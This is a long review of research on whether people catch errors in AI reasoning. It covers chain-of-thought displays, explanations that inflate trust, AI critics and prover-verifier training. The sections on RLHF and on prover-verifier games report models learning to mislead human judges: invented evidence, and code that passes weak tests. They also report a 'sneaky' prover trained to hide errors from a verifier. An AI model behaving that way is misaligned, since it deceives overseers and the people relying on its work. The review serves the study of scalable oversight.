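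Deutsch and Oca contrast their results with *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), a study of programmers. It compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers on Stack Overflow, a programming question-and-answer site. Participants failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and 52% of its answers to 517 questions contained an error, a rate that is weak evidence about current models.

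The 39% comes from only 12 people, 11 of them students. They had 20 minutes to rate pairs of answers to up to eight questions, and finished about five each. They could run the code and search the documentation, but not consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Seven said that logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had made wrong answers seem right. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real link.

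Programming answers can be wrong in ways that a derivation usually isn't, for example by recommending a function that doesn't exist. Checking such a claim means looking outside the answer, which these participants didn't have time to do. That may explain much of the gap between 39% and the 7.9% in the engineering study.

Familiarity seemed to matter more in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), in which 102 physics students rated four responses to each of three questions. The researchers had written one response to each question but attributed all four to ChatGPT. Students rated the researchers' response as the most accurate on the easy and medium questions. On the hardest question, about fluid dynamics, which most had not studied, they rated one of ChatGPT's responses just as highly. The students were rating responses rather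 than searching for errors, and the three questions differed in difficulty as well as familiarity.

### Learners who have other things to do

In all of these studies, the participants' main task was to judge the answers. People learning from a chatbot are trying to understand a subject, and they catch far fewer errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Tiffany Li and collaborators in which 177 people studied introductory statistics with a chatbot programmed to make specific factual errors. Learners could consult an online textbook or a search engine, and they could use a button under each response to report a problem for a small bonus.

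Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error. Some may have had doubts without pressing the report button, but the errors clearly affected participants' work. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for beginners. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. People who trusted the chatbot less reported errors correctly more often. Those with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors, whereas in Deutsch and Oca's survey the heavier AI users did worse. The tasks were too different for either result to show how experience with AI affects checking in general. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues,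 2026), a follow-up on chatbot design, attributes such failures to too much trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

The statistics errors were false facts, not faulty steps in a derivation, so the 15% doesn't transfer directly. But Zhou's participants flagged at least 71% of flawed solutions in every format, and the contrast suggests that a detection rate from people told to look for errors will overstate how many errors people catch while doing something else.

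### Doubt without the means to check

Even people evaluating a solution may judge it by the wrong things. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) gave 24 groups of three students a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini. The problem asked for a plot of the height of a small ball rolling down the inside of a spinning bowl. The model set up much of the physics but skipped the numerical integration needed for the plot, an omission that was not planted, and only roughly described the plot's shape.

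Before seeing the AI solution, 15 groups had spent half an hour solving a simpler problem about a sphere on a slope. Many of them accepted the AI solution largely because it looked polished and organised. Several others were sceptical, but their objections came from their own misconceptions about the physics. The other nine groups had spent the half-hour criticising an AI solution to the simpler problem, guided by 15 questions about its diagrams, physics, mathematics and logic. Several of these groups noticed the missing integration.

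Guided practice in criticism may therefore help with omissions. Borse and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and describe patterns without counting how many groups found each flaw. The final task used the same five categories as the guiding questions, so the second set of groups had a better idea of what the researchers wanted. The study included no correct solution, so it could not test whether these groups had also become more likely to object to correct work.

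People can also hesitate to accept correct solutions. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026), 20 trainee physics teachers in a Montevideo class attempted a problem about the electric field of a charged rod and then asked a chatbot to solve it. All 20 AI solutions were correct, but none of the trainees accepted one after a first reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting the solution after further checks, and four did not accept it.

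Twelve of the 20 had been unable to solve the problem, mainly because of the integrals, and they could not follow the AI's solution for the same reason. One refused to accept it, saying of the integration steps, "I do not know whether they are correct". That was sensible, but this person would have responded the same way if the steps had been wrong. Of the eight who had solved at least part of the problem, two also did not accept the solution, one because the AI used a different method from the one taught in class.

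Suárez and González first asked the students to list what they would look for in a valid solution, which encouraged caution. But the activity included no flawed solutions, so it can't show whether this caution would have helped the students catch an error.

### Long solutions, expert readers and rare errors

None of these experiments tested a long derivation. Zhou's team excluded solutions of more than seven steps because they might overburden participants, and Lim's solutions averaged fewer than four steps. A chain of thought from a current model can run to hundreds. There is no data on how detection changes with length, so it would be a mistake to extend the results by assuming that people miss a fixed share of errors per step. An interface that works for six quantities might fail for 200, because the graph would no longer fit on the screen.

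The readers were nearly all students. Professional mathematicians rejected plainly flawed proofs in all 60 judgments described earlier, but those proofs were short and written by people, and the mathematicians knew that researchers were studying how they read each one. Expertise alone may not explain the difference, because the undergraduates in Zhou's experiment knew enough to check grade-school arithmetic and still missed many errors at a pace of about a minute per solution. Testing mathematicians on the same problems at the same pace would help separate the effect of skill from the effect of care.

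Errors were also far more common than in a good model's output. If only 20 out of 1,000 solutions were flawed, readers as accurate as Lim's were with the plain chain would flag about 18 of them and 75 sound ones, so only about a fifth of their objections would be right. But the false-alarm rate behind this estimate comes from 26 readers, two of whom raised false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 25%. Across that range, the share of correct objections would fall from about two-thirds to one in 14. Measuring a rate of 8% to within five percentage points would take about 110 independent judgments of sound solutions for each format, roughly four times as many as Lim's team collected for the plain chain.

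## Experiments on whether visible steps inform or inflate trust

Showing people the steps behind an AI's answer usually makes them more willing to accept it, but it is much less certain that the steps help them judge whether it is correct. Most of the experiments in the previous section showed every reader the steps in some form, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the steps themselves. Measuring that effect requires a comparison group that sees only the answer.

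People who see the steps should accept more right answers whether the steps inform them or only inflate their trust. They should accept fewer wrong answers if the steps inform them, but more if the steps only inflate trust, because a worked solution looks competent even when it is wrong. In signal detection terms, information raises d′, a measure of how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, while inflation only moves the threshold at which they object.

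The overall accuracy of people's judgments is a poor measure of whether steps inform them or merely persuade them. Suppose people who see only the answer accept 60% of answers, right or wrong. Informative steps lead them to accept 75% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, while merely persuasive steps lead them to accept 75% of both. If the AI is right half the time, informative steps raise the share of correct judgments from 50% to 65%, and persuasive steps leave it at 50%. But if the AI is right 95% of the time, the share rises from 59% to 74% with informative steps and to 72.5% with persuasive ones. Persuasive steps then look nearly as good, even though people who see them accept three-quarters of the AI's wrong answers. Experiments therefore need to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

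### Exam problems with and without the working

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran the test closest to checking a derivation. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer them. The participants, high-school graduates recruited online, knew the basics of these subjects but mostly could not solve such problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment.

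The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw the model's raw chain of thought, and a third saw the answer with a summary of that chain of thought. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, and a fifth saw arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table gives the d′ calculated from the pooled rates.

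| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that reasoning traces increase acceptance "regardless of their correctness". Only the one-sided argument raised both rates, and for wrong answers the increase was under four points. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47.3%, and fell to 41.9% with the chain of thought.

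These differences are uncertain. Each condition has only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, and the paper reports no significance tests. If the judgments were independent, a difference as large as that between 60% and 75% would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the gain in d′ about 11% of the time. Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against because acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54% to 47%, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the judgments were not independent. Each person made eight, and half of the problems were the same for everyone. Reliably detecting a ten-point change in acceptance of wrong answers would take around 390 independent judgments per condition.

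Signs of inflation appear when the chain-of-thought readers are divided by how they felt about the chain. After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Reader's opinion of the chain | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
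| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When people felt that the chain had helped, they accepted nearly every answer, including 84% of the wrong ones. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they felt it hadn't helped, accepting 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Feeling helped was a poor sign that an answer was right, because 51 of the 113 chains that people called helpful led to a wrong answer. But people said whether a chain had helped after judging its answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

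### Explanations of facts

The clearest evidence of inflated trust comes from factual questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard two-choice questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI assistant answered half of them incorrectly. The researchers varied whether each answer included a paragraph of explanation and whether it included links to sources.

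| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Averaged over the conditions with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 70% to 79% and with wrong answers from 73% to 80%. Even without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the team had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

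Explanations also made participants less interested in asking follow-up questions, which probably made them less likely to discover a mistake later. Without explanations or sources, they wanted to ask a follow-up question after 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%.

An explanation of a fact mostly adds further claims, such as population figures, which a reader can't confirm without looking them up. A derivation, at least in principle, contains what a competent reader needs to test its steps. This difference may be why the chains of thought in the exam experiment did no measurable harm when the answer was wrong, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

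*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that compared explanations with evidence. Eighty people judged claims that crowdworkers had written to be hard to verify. The AI was GPT-3.5, which judged about 78% of the claims correctly, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| What readers saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
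|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), but people took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. Explanations helped more than passages when the AI was right but less when it was wrong. At the rates in the table, explanations give better overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. A better model would therefore make explanations look more useful even if people still failed to catch its mistakes.

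No group in this experiment saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, so the wrong verdict alone may have caused people's mistakes. Kim's experiment and the exam experiment don't have this problem, because both included a group that saw only the answer.

### Longer answers and more confident ones

Steps also make an answer longer, and length alone can raise people's confidence in it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was right. In one experiment, with 179 participants, the AI either gave only its answer and how sure it was, or added a short or long explanation. The typical length was 24 to 34 words for short explanations and 64 to 115 for long ones, depending on the model.

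Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with none. To measure how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones, the team calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference.

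The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which users don't normally see, contained more information than their explanations conveyed. The probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. In the simple signal detection model, those scores correspond to a d′ of roughly 1 for the probabilities and 0.3 for the readers.

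Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the AI's wording matched its internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In this subset, people's confidence followed the AI's actual accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. This was a reanalysis of existing data, and no group of participants received only matched wording. The matched wording also didn't improve people's own answers to the questions.

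Asking for a hesitant explanation can also introduce new errors. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the AI correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A careful reader would be right to object to that step, even though the answer is correct.

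In an observational study of 16 people using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues also found that more text raised confidence. Each participant answered questions once and then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation. In 47 repeated attempts, participants changed their answer only three times, but their confidence rose 19 times and fell eight times. Some said they felt surer because they had received more information or because ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

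Tone seems to work differently when it is spread through the reasoning. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers reported fewer errors in confident explanations than in hedged ones, but rated their trust almost the same, at 2.70 and 2.56 out of 7. In Steyvers's experiment, an explicit "I am not sure that the answer is A" strongly affected confidence. Scattered words such as "might" and "clearly" may instead affect how closely people read, or how readily they object, without changing the trust they report.

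### Agreeing with the verdict

Park's experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* is the largest test of whether people notice faults in AI reasoning, but it used moral judgments about images, not mathematics. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and the team planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in others. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

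| Explanation | Reported an error | d′ | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 51% | 78% |

People missed about 60% of omissions and about a third of the other two types of error. The d′ values show that a general reluctance to report errors alone doesn't explain this difference, since everyone answered the same question and the comparison uses the same false-alarm rate.

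The last two columns separate explanations whose verdict matched the dataset's moral label from those whose verdict didn't. A wrong verdict made people report errors much more often, even when the reasoning was sound, but it didn't make them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. When the verdict was wrong, d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.5 for contradictions and from about 1.3 to 0.6 for omissions. This resembles belief bias in short logical arguments. The pattern is less certain than it looks, because readers may reasonably suspect that any argument for a wrong verdict contains an error, even if nobody planted one.

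Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) and negatively with reporting an error (−0.45). The negative correlation would also appear if people checked the reasoning and lowered their trust when they found a fault, though Park and colleagues describe trust as decoupled from scrutiny. Participants who caught a planted error rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed one rated it at 3.12, nearly the same as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). People therefore did respond to errors they noticed, and the problem was the ones they missed, especially omissions. In 27.5% of the omission cases, a reader missed the error and rated agreement or trust at 5 or higher, about twice the share for other types of error.

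Some of this may apply to derivations. In mathematics, as in spreadsheets, omissions are probably harder to notice than other errors. People are probably also more willing to object when the final answer is implausible.

The detection rates shouldn't be carried over to long derivations. Readers could spot an invented detail by looking at the picture, but they have no similar way to check a false step in an unfamiliar proof. Nearly everyone also has an opinion about whether behaviour is acceptable, while someone reading a long calculation often has no idea what the answer should be. Their trust might then depend less on whether they agree with the conclusion and more on how the working looks. Participants also only had to say whether there was an error, so nobody knows how many of those who reported one could have pointed to it.

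### Steps as a warning

Explanations can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. In Kim's experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, making Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

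Nineteen participants mentioned contradictions as a reason for rejecting an answer. Still, seven in ten accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted, close to the 73% who accepted wrong answers without an explanation. The contradictions seem only to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. The comparison rests on three questions, which may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the contradictions.

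Sources helped more. Without an explanation, links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When people clicked, they overcame a wrong answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when links were available but unused. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary use.

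In one case from the ChatGPT sessions, the question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles from each square to the next. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, so its doubling gave the wrong answer. The participant first accepted the answer, then checked sources and corrected it. Someone who didn't know the size of a Go board could not have found the error just by reading the calculation carefully.

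People who trust an AI less don't necessarily rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links individual claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants reported trusting the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they didn't rely on the AI significantly less. Several participants made few edits because they were short of time. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in reliance.

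### When steps inform and when they persuade

Steps can inform only readers who are able to judge them, but readers who can solve the problem themselves may need the steps less. In the exam experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 58.9% when they saw the chain. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, the figures were 47.4% and 61.7%. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 63.6% when they saw the chain. They had already written down their own answer and could compare it with the AI's, and reading a long chain may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. These subgroups are small, so the reversal could be due to chance.

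People who know little about the subject gain less from disagreeing with the AI. When Steyvers's participants overrode its answers to multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Doubting the AI more without better understanding would make such readers less accurate.

The effort of checking also matters, as it did in the maze experiment. A summary of a chain of thought takes less effort to read but can take more effort to check. In one example from the exam experiment, the full chain showed the steps of an integration by parts, which the summary replaced with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and the result. A reader would have to redo the integral to check it. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary instead of the raw chain, so this is the version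 most people see.

Visible steps may also help readers more with locating an error than with noticing that there is one. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, readers given a direct answer detected planted errors about as often as readers given a plain chain of thought, but they were much worse at identifying the faulty step.

Whether visible steps help readers find an error probably depends a good deal on the type of error. Steps can help when the error conflicts with something else on the page, such as an earlier line or a figure in the question, because a reader can notice the conflict without knowing the right answer. They help much less with a missing case or a false premise that the reader doesn't recognise. A derivation with that kind of error can be consistent throughout, and people may become more confident in it as they read more of it.

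## Experiments that retrain the model or assist the reader

The experiments so far took the AI's text as given and measured how well readers found errors in it. Other experiments retrained the model that writes the text, which can make its mistakes easier or harder to see. Others gave readers an AI assistant that points to possible errors, which is more help than the layouts Zhou and colleagues tested.

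### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. If raters overlook certain errors, this process can reward the model for making them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it.

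The researchers trained small open models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

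| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated ratings | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

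The training made people approve of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They put in no less effort after the model was retrained. They used the full three minutes on the arguments both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

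The time limits probably affected the results a lot. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which few people can read in three minutes. Judges therefore had to rely on the model's argument, and after training its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The results are weak evidence of how well someone with an afternoon could check a derivation.

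The programming task is closer to checking a derivation. Before training, Wen and colleagues found that the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program they judged. There were too few human ratings of programs to train on, so the team simulated them by rewarding the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This signal agreed with a student's judgment nearly as well as another student's did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). But the researchers had built a known weakness of the judges into the reward, so it is not very surprising that the model came to exploit it.

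The retrained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students found them hard to follow and relied on tests instead. In one case, the retrained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set. It had a clear structure, and the faulty function was easy to find.

The same thing could happen in mathematics. Testing a formula on a few simple values is a good way to catch accidental errors, but it would be a weaker check on a model that had learned to get the simple values right.

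When the team instead trained the models on whether their outputs were correct, people were misled much less often. Most of the problem therefore seems to have come from the human ratings, not from reinforcement learning in general. But training on correctness can also make a model's work harder to check, in a different way.

### Training for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Readers given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. According to OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve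 legibility of language model outputs* (2024), readers made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained versions of the model.

To keep solutions legible, meaning easy to follow and check, Kirchner and colleagues set a strong model, the prover, against a weak one, the verifier. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round of training had two phases:

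1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

In the next round, the verifier's training data also included the new solutions. Tricks that had worked on the verifier before were now less likely to work, so the sneaky prover had to find others. The helpful prover had to write solutions that the stricter verifier would still accept.

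Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth the size of the prover. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers had not tuned these runs thoroughly, so these limits may not be fundamental.

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgments of solutions from the helpful prover, the model trained only for correctness, and the starting model. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Readers judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds of its training. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

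The team asked people to judge the whole solution, not just its answer, but marked each solution right or wrong by its answer alone. A reader who rejected a solution with a correct answer because the steps made no sense would have been counted as mistaken. Some of the readers' errors on the correctness-only solutions may have been reasonable objections to the steps.

### What legibility costs

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. OpenAI says the helpful prover achieved half of the possible improvement, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

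The more legible model isn't obviously better for the reader. Out of 100 problems, it gets 40 wrong, while the more accurate model gets 20 wrong. A reader would therefore accept fewer wrong answers from the legible model only if the share of its errors they missed was less than half the share they missed with the accurate model. The case for legibility is stronger if mistakes are serious and the reader can discard any solution that looks doubtful.

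The sneaky prover also shows how errors change when a model is trained to hide them. Early in training, its wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with the error confined to a small part. In one later solution, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that number, giving four gallons and $100 each, when the right answer is three gallons and $75 each.

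People also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, but this result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Its ten participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the trend.

The legibility tax may come partly from using the same text to find an answer and to justify it to a reader. Kim and Lee had one model solve each problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained with roughly Kirchner's method got 22.3%.

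The translator has to keep the solver's answer, so it writes up wrong answers too. During training, it lost reward if such a write-up was unusually convincing to the verifier, but it can't determine in advance which answers are wrong. Kim and Lee thought the translations became shorter and better structured, but they did not test them on people. They also used Llama 2, a model from 2023, so their paper doesn't show how large the tax would be for a current model.

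Newer models seem to have the problem that motivated this work. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, and the models' chains of thought can be hard to follow. In a 2026 survey described later in this section, experienced users complained that the chains were too long and repetitive, and that it was hard to connect conclusions to their premises. This fits Kirchner's result for correctness-only training, but the survey didn't measure how many errors people missed. Recchia and colleagues think it plausible that solutions become less legible as problems get harder, and they ask whether a helpful prover would then start to rely on misleading arguments.

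### Critics for summaries and code

The other approach leaves the text unchanged and gives the reader an AI critic, a model that writes objections to another model's work. In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages, and showed some of them eight objections from a model. To test detection, the team had people write misleading summaries with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, though the margins of error were wide, with a standard error of about five points for each figure.

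A critic can also suggest problems that don't exist. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections from assisted readers to be valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted readers. Assisted readers raised 0.96 valid objections per summary, compared with 0.62 for unassisted readers, and the published shares imply that they also raised more invalid ones, about 0.39 compared with 0.23.

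Saunders and colleagues also found that models could often recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw. In the terms used for human readers, the models were better at detection than at localisation. Such a critic might be more useful if it could also warn the reader that an answer is probably wrong even when it can't explain the flaw.

A summary is usually easier to check against its source than a derivation is to check step by step, so code is a closer comparison. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. Its training also used human ratings, which could have produced critiques that sounded good but were wrong, much as in Wen's experiment. To guard against this, the team had contractors plant subtle bugs in the programs and then rate the critiques, so the contractors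 knew of at least one real bug and could see whether a critique mentioned it.

The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run code and look things up. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT still each caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the specialised libraries. The researchers say that some people could surely outperform the models.

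Planted bugs were more severe than the errors ChatGPT had made by itself, and harder for people to spot. On ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the team took these errors from cases where a contractor had already noticed a clear problem, so the sample left out the errors that people miss.

### Teams of people and critics

In the same study, some contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft that they could edit, delete or add to. Their reviews were much more complete than those written by people working alone. The assisted reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Reviews by people working alone contained the fewest of both.

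| Reviewer | Completeness | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractors therefore mainly helped by removing the critic's bad objections, not by finding errors it had missed. They did not remove every bad objection, since the teams' reviews still contained more invented bugs than unaided reviews did.

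The teams made fewer false objections than CriticGPT alone would make at the same level of completeness. Adjusting the critic could not achieve this. Versions that caught more bugs also tended to report more that did not exist, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any given bug. In signal detection terms, such adjustments mostly move the threshold for reporting a problem.

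McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time.

The 24% comes only from answers the critic had objected to, which were probably worse than average, so the critique itself may explain only part of the gap between the two percentages. The other 76% of objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating. A reader who relied on such a critic would spend much of their time on minor or wrong complaints.

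### Flagging steps in a long chain of thought

Critics usually comment on a few passages of a short text, but in *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a system for chains of thought with dozens of steps or more. They began with an online survey in which nine experienced users of reasoning models inspected a flawed chain and described how they looked for errors.

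The nine participants used different strategies. One first considered whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked at key assumptions and results, and a third searched passages where the model repeated itself. Several lost track of how conclusions depended on premises when the model revised earlier claims. Some wanted a tool to check each step for them. The group is too small and too expert to represent ordinary users, but their experiences suggest what kind of help people might want.

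ReasonDiag treats each sentence as a step. A language model decides which steps make a checkable claim and which earlier steps each one depends on. The system then looks for two kinds of error:

- **Factual errors.** The system searches the web for evidence about the claim. If the sources conflict, or if it finds none, it flags the step.
- **Logical errors.** A language model translates the step and its premises into symbolic formulas. Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, then checks whether the step follows. The system flags even a small leap or an unstated assumption.

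The logical test can in principle find omissions. In the earlier calculus problem, for example, the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises because they leave out the endpoints. But the translating model might supply the writer's unstated assumption without marking it as an addition. A strict test will also flag many harmless gaps, since competent writers often leave out obvious reasons.

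The interface shows the chain as a diagram, with suspect steps in red and lines from them to the later steps that depend on them. In one trial, a mathematics undergraduate used it on a 97-step calculation. She started from the final answer, followed the red line back and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it by one.

Chen and colleagues tested the flagging on 13 chains from DeltaBench, the collection of long AI solutions introduced earlier. Ten annotators labelled the 1,171 checkable sentences. The table shows average results over the chains for ReasonDiag and for asking GPT-5 directly whether each sentence was wrong.

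| Method | Wrong sentences flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| Asking GPT-5 directly | 65.8% | 43.2% |

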